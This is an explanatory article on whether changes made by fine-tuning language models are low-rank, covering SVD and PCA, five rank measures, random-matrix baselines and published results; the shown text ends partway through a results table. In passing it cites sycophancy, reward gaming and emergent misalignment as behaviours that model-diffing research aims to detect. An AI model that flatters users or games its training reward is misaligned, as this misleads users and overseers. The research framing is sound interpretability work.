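# Is the change made by fine-tuning low-rank? Principal component analysis of weight and activation differences

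## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network on new data. Developers use it to turn a language model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers questions, or to specialize an assistant in a field such as medicine or code. It changes the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, but not its architecture, so anyone who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other. Researchers often ask whether the difference is "low-rank", which means roughly that it lies along a few of the hundreds or thousands of directions available. They usually check with singular value decomposition (SVD) and principal component analysis (PCA), two closely related ways of finding the main directions in a table of numbers.

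The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the *fine-tuned model* is the same model afterwards. Developers often fine-tune in stages, with the output of one stage as the base for the next, so a base model may already have been fine-tuned.

### Two things to subtract

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers at each token position, called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector after a given layer is that layer's *activation*, h.

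Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. An m × n weight matrix W turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, and training adjusts the matrix's entries. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured seven of these matrices per layer, for a total of 168 in the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in Qwen3-8B. Four of the seven are in the attention part, which moves information between token positions, and three are in the part that works on each position separately.

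Subtracting weights gives one *weight difference* per matrix:

ΔW = W (fine-tuned) − W (base)

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning requires no input text. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf compared, the differences were between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights.

Subtracting activations requires running both models on the same text. At a chosen layer and token position, the *activation difference* is

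δ = h (fine-tuned) − h (base)

which is the definition in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The text has to be identical, because if each model writes its own reply the positions soon stop corresponding. Repeating the subtraction over many texts and positions gives N such vectors, and stacking them as rows produces the difference matrix D, with N rows and d columns. Unlike ΔW, D depends on the choice of text.

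Activation differences can be large enough to analyse even when the cosine similarity is close to 1, which means the same direction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after training kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 across four fine-tuning tasks. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by a vector a fifth as long as either of them.

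Both subtractions assume that the fine-tuned model was trained from the base model, which is not always true of published checkpoints. Altaf found that the released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine of 0.00 with the main released base model across all 112 matrices. The two did not even share a random starting point. The instruction-tuned model appears to have been trained from a late pre-training checkpoint stored on a separate branch, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. Using the wrong base is easy to miss, because the difference between the two unrelated models was about as concentrated as the real update.

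### SVD, PCA and what each one centres

Each row of D can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. The arrowheads form a round ball if fine-tuning pushed the activations in all directions, and something closer to a cigar or a pancake if it pushed them mostly along two or three. SVD finds the axis through the origin along which the arrows have the greatest total squared length, then the best axis perpendicular to that one, and so on. The square of each axis's singular value is the total squared length along that axis. A steep drop in the singular values means that a few axes account for most of the arrows' total squared length.

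PCA does the same after moving the starting point to the middle of the cloud. It is the SVD of D after D has been centred by subtracting each column's average. Textbooks often describe PCA through the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix instead, which gives the same components. *Benchmarking large-scale single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, a genomics paper with a short introduction to PCA, explains both methods.

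Centring the table of activation differences can greatly change the result. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, SVD of the uncentred table finds one direction that accounts for the whole change, while PCA finds none, because every row equals the average and centring leaves only zeros. The average, called the *mean shift*, is part of what training did, so an analyst who centres the table has to examine it separately.

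*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses PCA on activation differences to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave well outside that set. The researchers recorded activations before and after the training, ran PCA on the differences from the training prompts, and tested how well the resulting components reconstructed the differences on evaluation prompts.

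For a weight difference there is no cloud of samples, and a more mechanical reading of SVD is useful. Any ΔW is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the vs are perpendicular directions in the matrix's input, the us are perpendicular directions in its output, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Each piece takes the component of the input along its v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that multiple of u to the output. The rank of ΔW is the number of pieces with σ above zero. Keeping the first k pieces gives the closest rank-k matrix to ΔW, and the error is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values left out. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (Ryu, Seo and Yoo, 2023) used this approximation to shrink fine-tuned models for storage.

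Weight studies usually take the SVD of ΔW without centring it. The rows of a weight matrix are not samples from a population, and a zero in ΔW already means that training left that entry unchanged. People sometimes still call the procedure "PCA on the weights". As Altaf notes, real weight differences have full rank in the strict sense, so every interesting claim about low rank relies on a less strict measure of how fast the singular values fall.

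PCA can also be applied across many fine-tuned models to test whether their weights vary along shared directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 1,200 models, including 500 fine-tunes of the language model Mistral-7B, and reported that a few directions capture most of the variation within each architecture. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating network weights, describes this finding as preliminary. The finding does not settle the rank of any single update, since even full-rank updates can be nearly identical to each other. *Adapters as Data* (2026) samples from a population of about 65,000 fine-tunes of an image generator, mainly in a version where each weight difference has rank one. How many directions that whole collection needs is still unknown, because rank-one updates can all point in different directions.

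### Why people expected low rank

The expectation goes back to an experiment by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They collected all the weights of a model into one long vector θ and allowed it to move only as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pre-trained model, P is a fixed random projection and z is a short list of trainable numbers. Then they raised the length of z until the result reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. That length is their estimate of the task's *intrinsic dimension*. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, about 200 numbers were enough on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 on a larger set of question pairs. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed roughly 1,600 and 8,000. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers,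 and in a model that they trained from scratch the requirement fell as pre-training went on.

The result is striking, but the threshold for success is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, then 76.5% counts as success. Intrinsic dimension is also different from matrix rank. Changing a single trainable number in z moves every weight in the model along a fixed random pattern, and the part of that pattern in each matrix will generally have full rank. So a fine-tune with an intrinsic dimension of one could still have a full-rank ΔW in every matrix.

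Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, made the step to matrices, and they presented it as a hypothesis: if fine-tuning needs few dimensions, perhaps the weight changes also have a low "intrinsic rank". Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the change:

W + ΔW = W + BA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so the product BA cannot have rank above r, which is kept small. In GPT-3, where these matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, a full ΔW has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one LoRA update has only 24,576 parameters. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 and tested the model on translating questions into database queries. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, with run-to-run variation of about half a point. They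 did not expect a small r to work for every task. For example, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language absent from pre-training.

Many of the fine-tuned models open to inspection were trained with LoRA, which forces ΔW to be low-rank, so finding low rank in them is not a discovery. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), for instance, mostly uses r = 64, and in those runs each ΔW matrix can have at most 64 non-zero singular values. We can still measure how unevenly the energy is distributed among those 64.

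### A low-rank solution may exist without training reaching it

LoRA's success shows that good low-rank solutions exist, at least for the tasks people have tried. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain rank, so it may not end up at one of them.

As a toy case, suppose that fitting the training data requires only that a matrix's output change by y for one particular input x. Adding the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² achieves this. So does adding that matrix plus any other matrix that sends x to zero, and the sum can have any rank up to the maximum. These solutions fit the data equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on the optimiser, the starting point and the noise in training. Aghajanyan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that standard gradient descent stays in such a small subspace, though they thought experiments suggested that it does.

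Hu and colleagues compared the directions in LoRA updates trained at rank 8 and rank 64. The top direction overlapped strongly between the two runs, but most others did not, and they suspected that the remainder was largely noise from training. Because both runs used LoRA, the comparison does not cover unrestricted fine-tuning.

A related problem shows the same gap. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains "translators", matrices that convert a model's activation at a middle layer into a form from which the model's own output step can predict the next token. For GPT-2 Small, the difference between a translator trained without restriction and the identity matrix is not low-rank. Its best rank-64 approximation keeps 59% of its energy, and cutting it down to rank 64 after training raises the prediction error at the final layer by 54%. Yet a translator held to rank 64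 from the start comes within 7% of the unrestricted one, so a low-rank solution existed that unrestricted training did not find. The paper's explanation, which also fits the toy case, is that two matrices only have to agree on the activations that the model actually produces.

These translators are not fine-tuned models, so they show only that the gap is possible. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from full fine-tuning of SAM-3, an image-segmentation model. Most of the energy in the weight changes lay in relatively few directions. Yet on colon scans, rebuilding selected weight changes from their strongest directions alone did not recover the full model's performance, and compact methods such as LoRA often made their changes in different parts of the network.

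The gap runs the other way too. A ΔW with hundreds of active directions does not show that the task needed hundreds.

### What a low-rank answer would be good for

A low-rank change would take less space to store, but safety researchers care about it because it would be easier to inspect. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) makes the case for "model diffing", the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training and makes more targeted changes, so the difference should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also arise during fine-tuning, such as flattering the user or gaming the training reward. If the change lay in twenty directions, a person could study each one by looking up which texts push activations along it, then adding it to the model's activations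 and observing how the output changes.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, researchers averaged δ at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 ordinary web texts, then added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes began to put recipes into unrelated replies. An AI agent with access to these results was over 30 times better at naming specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. However, these were narrow fine-tunes made for research, and mixing ordinary pre-training text into the training data removed most of the effect. The researchers warn that broader training, such as chat-tuning, may look different. We also can't infer from an informative average how many other directions the change uses.

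People have also hoped to draw broader conclusions from the rank. Altaf describes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mostly teaches a model what style to answer in. If that were true, one might expect the training to make a small, structured change to the weights, and several groups have looked for one.

"Is the change low-rank?" therefore covers three questions. For weights, the question is whether each ΔW has most of its energy in a few singular directions. For activations, it is whether the δs lie close to a few directions on a stated set of texts, positions and layers. For behaviour, it is whether a model that keeps only a few directions of the change still acts like the fine-tuned one. The answers can differ. A given set of texts may involve only a few of the input directions that ΔW affects, and Dumas and colleagues suspect that part of the activation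 difference between base and chat models is noise that does not affect behaviour.

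## Measures of rank and why they disagree

Exact rank, which counts every singular value above zero, is nearly useless for a real fine-tune. A matrix has less than full rank only if some of its rows or columns are exact linear combinations of the others, and almost any small change breaks that relation. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has rank one. Changing one entry to 1.0001 raises the rank to two, even though the second singular value is only about 0.00005, compared with about 2 for the first.

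Training and rounding both change each row of a large matrix slightly differently. Developers usually release weights in bf16, which keeps 8 significant bits of each number, and Altaf describes the resulting rounding error as a small noise matrix added to ΔW. Even a LoRA update usually becomes full-rank once someone adds it to the base weights and rounds the sum.

Researchers use at least five less strict measures, and for the same matrix these can give anything from 5 to 1,000.

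### Five formulas

Each measure starts from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, where r is the smaller of m and n and so the highest rank possible. Most of them use the energy shares

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

which add up to 1. The same formulas apply to the difference matrix D of activations.

The *threshold count* is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest one, for instance 1%:

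number of i with σᵢ ≥ 0.01 σ₁

Standard software computes "rank" in the same way, with a far smaller cutoff that depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

The *90% energy rank* is the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy:

smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9

The 90% cutoff is arbitrary, since no property of the matrix determines it. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes cutoffs of 80% or 90% as simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) calls any choice of share arbitrary, so it also reports two measures that don't use a cutoff.

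One of those is the *entropy effective rank*, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed because an algorithm that improves a matrix in small steps cannot minimise a whole number. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, take the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate:

qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

entropy effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is distributed, and taking its exponential converts it to a count, so k equal shares give exactly k. The shares are computed from σ rather than σ², which makes a large difference.

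The *participation ratio* squares the energy shares before adding them:

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + … + pᵣ²)

The *stable rank* uses only the share of the strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁² = 1 / p₁

Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin describe the stable rank in *Sampling from large matrices* as a stable relaxation of the rank, meaning that a small change to the matrix changes it only a little. In the 2 × 2 example, the altered entry doubles the exact rank but changes the stable rank by less than one part in a billion. Rudelson and Vershynin call this quantity the "numerical rank", but other authors use that name for a threshold count, so a numerical rank reported in a paper could be either of two very different numbers.

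Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change any of the five measures. If exactly k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, four of the measures give k, and the 90% energy rank gives 0.9k, rounded up. Those four disagree when the nonzero singular values are unequal.

### One matrix, five answers

For example, a matrix with 1,000 directions could have 20% of its energy in the first direction and the other 80% spread equally over the remaining 999, about 0.08% each.

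The stable rank is 1/0.2 = 5. For the participation ratio, the first direction contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of squares and the other 999 together add about 0.00064, so the result is 1/0.04064, or about 25. The first direction holds 20% of the energy, so reaching 90% takes another 875 directions at about 0.08% each, which makes the 90% energy rank 876.

The entropy effective rank is computed from the singular values themselves. If the total energy is 1, the first is √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and each of the others is about 0.0283. All the singular values add up to about 28.7, so the first direction has only 1.6% of this sum, compared with 20% of the energy. The entropy of the new shares is about 6.88, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 972. Each weak singular value is 6.3% of the largest, so the threshold count is 1,000 with the 1% cutoff but would be 1 with a 10% cutoff.

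None of these measures counts the directions that matter. The stable rank of 5 means that the total energy equals that of five directions as strong as the first, but the matrix doesn't have five such directions. Its five strongest hold 20.3% of the energy, and its 25 strongest hold 21.9%. Del Giudice makes the same point about effective dimension, which is the number of *equal* dimensions that would be equivalent in some respect. An elongated ellipsoid can have an effective dimension of exactly 2 without resembling a flat disc.

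Stable rank also lacks some properties that people expect of a rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that deleting a row or a column can increase it. In the example, removing the top direction raises the stable rank from 5 to 999. The paper also shows that the stable rank of a sum can exceed the sum of the stable ranks. Suppose one stage of fine-tuning produces a weight difference with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, and a later stage exactly reverses the strongest part. Each stage has a stable rank close to 1, but the total change has a stable rank of 3. So we can't calculate the stable rank of a whole training pipeline, or even an upper bound on it, from the stable ranks of its stages.

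### Why the answers differ

Three of the measures are versions of one formula. For a number α called the order, the Rényi effective rank is

R_α = (p₁^α + … + pᵣ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At order 0 every nonzero share counts as 1, so the result is the exact rank. The threshold count is the same count without the smallest singular values. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the entropy of the energy shares. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As the order goes to infinity, only the largest share matters and the result approaches the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a study of a training algorithm, derives this last limit.

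Raising a share to a higher power shrinks small shares much more than large ones. In the example, the top direction makes up 0.1% of the sum at order 0, 20% at order 1 and 98% at order 2. The corresponding effective ranks are 1,000, about 414 and about 25, and they approach 5 as the order grows. A high order is therefore better for checking whether a few directions stand out, and a low order is better for checking whether the rest is negligible.

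For any matrix, R_α never increases with α. A participation ratio far above the stable rank is therefore not a finding about fine-tuning, though the size of the gap gives information about the shape of the spectrum.

The 90% energy rank and the entropy effective rank fall outside the family. Roy and Vetterli's entropy effective rank has the same form as the order-1 measure but uses shares of σ instead of σ². Shares of σ are more equal, so it gives 972 in the example, where the order-1 value is 414. Papers use both versions. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) uses σ and mentions σ² as an alternative, while *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) normalises eigenvalues and credits Roy and Vetterli for the measure.

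This mistake is easy to make in PCA because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are proportional to the squared singular values of the data table. If the data table had the example's spectrum, its entropy effective rank would be 972, while that of its covariance matrix would be 414. The stable rank would be 5 for the table and 1.02 for the covariance matrix. Papers on activations often compute these quantities from the covariance matrix, so comparing their results with results on weights requires checking which matrix each paper used.

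The entropy measure and the participation ratio can still differ when both are computed from the covariance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both to the diversity of language-model output, notes that they often agree on which of two spectra is more spread out but can give quite different numbers when the spectrum has a heavy tail, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

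### What a random matrix would give

Whether a stable rank of 200 out of 1,000 is low depends on the stable rank of a random matrix of the same size. That baseline is below 1,000 because random matrices also have unequal singular values.

The *Marchenko–Pastur law* describes how unequal. Take an m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. When the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

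(√n − √m)s and (√n + √m)s

and the law gives their density in between. With γ = m/n and λ = σ²/(ns²), the density of the λs is

f(λ) = √((λ − a)(b − λ)) / (2πγλ), where a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

The result depends very little on the distribution of the individual entries, which makes the law useful well beyond Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

The stable rank follows in one step. The total energy is about mns², since there are mn entries with an average square of s². The strongest direction has an energy of about (√m + √n)²s². Dividing the first by the second gives

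stable rank of a random matrix ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is n²/(4n) = n/4, a quarter of full rank, because the strongest direction of a random square matrix has energy 4ns², four times the average of ns². The singular values of a more elongated random matrix are closer to equal, so its baseline is higher. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two independent random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The stable rank was within 0.01 of the prediction for every matrix shape, at about 0.25 of full rank for the 896 × 896 matrices and 0.54 for the 128 × 896 ones. A stable rank at a quarter of the maximum is therefore what noise gives in the square matrices and less than half of what it gives in the 128 × 896 ones.

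The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives baselines for the other measures. For the participation ratio, the baseline is mn/(m + n), which is half of full rank for a square matrix. The table compares the worked example with a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix, with the noise values calculated from the law.

| Measure | Worked example | Random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 1,000 | about 987 |
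| Entropy effective rank | about 972 | about 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 876 | about 510 |
| Participation ratio | about 25 | about 500 |
| Stable rank | 5 | about 250 |

The example is 50 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank and about 20 times more by participation ratio, but it is *less* concentrated than noise by the other three measures, at the top of the table. Those three depend mostly on the tail of the singular values, which is perfectly flat in the example but falls almost to zero in a square random matrix. Real weight differences do not have flat tails, and Altaf found that they scored below noise on every measure, though only slightly below on the threshold count.

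Altaf reports each result as a gap, which is one minus the ratio of the measured value to the noise value. A gap of 0 means the update is like noise, and a gap near 1 means it is far more concentrated than noise. This is sensible, but gaps on different measures are only roughly comparable. For example, the threshold count of a random matrix is already close to the maximum, so an update whose count is also near the maximum has almost no gap, however strong its top direction is.

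### Counting the directions that exceed noise

A single number for the whole spectrum can't show which directions stand out. Statisticians have worked on that problem for decades as the question of how many components to keep in a PCA.

John Horn's *parallel analysis* (1965) compares the data with simulated data that have no common structure. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the procedure and its later variants. The analyst simulates many tables of the same size, with the same variance in each column but no correlation between columns, and runs PCA on each. The analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the simulated first eigenvalues, then compares the second with the simulated second ones, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Horn required each eigenvalue to exceed the simulated average, while later users often require it to exceed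 the 95th percentile. A popular variant from 1992 creates the comparison tables by shuffling the entries of each column separately, which avoids assuming a distribution. The analyst has to centre the table first, because shuffling doesn't change a column's average.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which applied PCA to AI models' scores on six benchmarks, two rules give different numbers of components. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so an older rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, would have kept the second component. The paper kept only one component because 1.49 was below 1.92, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in 10,000 shuffled tables.

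Parallel analysis can miss real directions when one direction dominates the spectrum. Shuffling turns the dominant direction's energy into extra noise in the comparison tables, which raises the threshold that smaller directions must pass. Dobriban and Owen call this "shadowing." In a square matrix with 1,000 directions, for example, noise can produce a direction with up to about 0.4% of the total energy. If one real direction holds 20%, the noise in the remainder can produce a direction with only about 0.32% of the total. A second real direction with 0.36% would fail the ordinary test, even though it is larger than anything the remaining noise could produce.

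Their remedy, deflation, subtracts the accepted component and recalculates the bar from what remains. Each subtraction lowers the bar and may admit another component, so deflation can keep too many. On human genetic data, they judged that ordinary parallel analysis and plain deflation both kept too many components, and they preferred a version with a stricter cutoff. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

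Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, ask something slightly different. They assume that the observed matrix is an unknown low-rank matrix plus noise with independent entries of standard deviation s, and look for the cutoff that reconstructs the low-rank part with the smallest squared error. For an n × n matrix the answer is

(4/√3)·√n·s ≈ 2.309·√n·s

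which lies above 2√n·s, the largest singular value that noise alone would produce. If s is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. In the 1,000-direction example, taken as a square matrix, this rule keeps one direction.

A direction can be detected once its singular value exceeds about 2, but including it makes the estimate of the matrix more accurate only above 2.309. Gavish and Donoho illustrate their model with a 100 × 100 matrix that contains two planted directions, of strength 1.7 and 2.5, in noise whose singular values end at about 2. Noise inflates a planted strength x to roughly x + 1/x, so the two appear at about 2.29 and 2.9. Both are above the noise, so a count of real directions should include them. But the first is just below 2.309, and noise has rotated it so far from its true orientation that including it in the estimate would add more error than it removes.

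It is unclear how well this model fits a weight difference. ΔW isn't a low-rank matrix measured with error, and the weak directions of a real update may not behave like independent random entries. The cutoff is also optimal for squared error in the weights, but the fine-tuned model's behaviour may depend on directions that contribute little to that error. I'd use both methods to find candidates worth testing. For ΔW, Altaf uses a similar but simpler method, counting the singular values that exceed the largest one in a Gaussian matrix of the same size.

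### Beating noise is not enough

A random matrix with independent entries is the least demanding baseline available. Training gives weight matrices strong directions, so the difference between almost any two trained matrices will contain some of them, even if neither model was trained from the other. For example, the difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of a random matrix. The stable rank of an ordinary pre-trained model's weights, with nothing subtracted, is also well below the random-matrix value.

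A spectrum also doesn't show which directions a change uses. Rotating ΔW changes its directions but leaves all five measures unchanged, along with the number of singular values above any cutoff. Two fine-tunes with identical spectra could therefore change the weights in completely different directions.

A claim that some kind of training makes a special change needs a stricter comparison than noise, and Altaf uses two. The first is with the pre-trained weight matrix, to see whether the update is more concentrated than the matrix it was added to. The second is with the update from another fine-tune of the same base model, using the same optimiser and number of training tokens but data without the content in question. If instruction data and Wikipedia articles produce equally concentrated updates, the concentration is not evidence about learning to follow instructions.

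## The singular values of weight changes

After full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, some researchers who took the SVD of ΔW called it strongly low-rank, while others called it nearly full-rank. They disagree mostly because they measured rank differently.

Ryu and colleagues report evidence that the change is low-rank. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on standard language-understanding tasks and took the SVD of its weight changes during training. They divided the singular values by the largest one and plotted them next to those of the base weights and the Marchenko–Pastur curve for a random matrix. The update's singular values soon fell off much faster than either reference, but they gave no number for this gap. Dividing by the largest singular value also makes the plot, like the stable rank, very sensitive to one strong direction. If the first singular value doubles, every other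 point drops by half.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and calculated the 90% energy rank of each ΔW at eight checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the ranks were already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and they rose with further training. They were higher in the MLP matrices, which work on each token position separately, than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

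In the full spectrum of one 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, the base and fine-tuned weights each needed about 2,000 directions to hold 90% of the energy, and ΔW had a similar spectrum. A random matrix of that size would need about 2,090, so the 90% energy rank barely distinguishes this update from noise.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, report still higher ranks. They compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include training on human preferences. In the four models whose ranks they list, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rank of ΔW averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Yet across ten published models, 68.5% to 96% of individual weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate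 example answers.

A weight change can be both sparse and full-rank. The 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has full rank although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. If training changes 5% of the entries in a matrix of this size, scattered throughout it, each row has about 200 changed entries, which is easily enough to make the rows linearly independent.

The 99% figure comes from counting singular values above a threshold, and Altaf points out that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the threshold they used. The result rules out updates of exactly low rank but shows very little about how an update's energy is spread across its singular values.

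### A few strong directions and a long tail

Altaf reconciles these findings by computing all the measures on the same updates and comparing each with noise. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, still under review, and its own training runs use two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. Altaf trained all their attention and MLP matrices on a single 6 GB graphics card, using the same optimiser settings for each dataset and making three passes of a little under 2 million tokens, with nearly the same token count across datasets.

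The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over matrices. The last column is the strongest direction's share of the energy. For noise, Altaf took the difference between two independent random initialisations of the same model.

| Matrix | Threshold count (1%) | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Top direction's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
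| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | | | | | | |
| SFT update | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Code update | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Shuffled-words update | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Preference update | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Preference update, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
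| Pre-trained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 0.6 |
| **SmolLM2-360M** | | | | | | |
| SFT update | 95.1 | 75.5 | 43.9 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Wikipedia update | 94.8 | 74.4 | 42.5 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Code update | 96.3 | 75.1 | 43.2 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Shuffled-words update | 86.3 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| Pre-trained weights | 98.2 | 84.1 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
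| Noise | 99.6 | 90.8 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 35.4 | 0.5 |

The Qwen SFT update has 97% of full rank when rank is measured by counting singular values above a threshold, and noise has nearly 100%. The update's stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. These results are compatible because the update has a few directions far stronger than anything noise would produce, along with a long tail of weak directions that together hold most of the energy.

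The Qwen SFT update is concentrated even without its top direction, with a stable rank of 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44% for noise. The choice of cutoff matters more. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value lowers the threshold count from 97% to 79% on Qwen and from 95% to 46% on SmolLM2, while the count for noise stays at 96%.

How concentrated the update is also depends on the type of matrix. In Qwen's 896 × 896 query matrices, which help determine the earlier positions a token attends to, the SFT update has a stable rank of about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. In the value matrices, which carry the information that moves between positions, the update is only about twice as concentrated as noise.

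The updates are also usually more concentrated than the pre-trained weights. The stable rank of the SFT, Wikipedia and code updates is about half that of the weights on Qwen, and between a seventh and a quarter of it on SmolLM2. The exception is Qwen's down projection, the last MLP matrix in each layer, where the SFT update and the weights have about the same stable rank.

Biderman and colleagues measured only continued pre-training on billions of tokens and thought that instruction tuning might give lower ranks. In Altaf's small instruction-tuning runs, capturing 90% of the energy still takes about half of the available directions, which is several hundred in most of Qwen's matrices.

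### Thirteen published pairs

Commercial post-training is longer and more varied than these runs, so Altaf repeated the measurements on thirteen pairs of published checkpoints. Seven pair a base model with its instruction-tuned release. Three cover successive stages of OLMo 2 1B: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). The other three pair Qwen models specialised in code or mathematics with their base models. The last column gives the number of singular values per matrix that exceed the largest singular value of a random matrix of the same shape and energy.

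| Pair | Size of ΔW relative to base weights | Weights stored as identical | Threshold count (1%) | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% | 97% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% | 96% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 96% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 99% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 22 |
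| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 97% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 1.5% | 99% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 2.1% | 98% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 94% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 137 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 91% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 114 |
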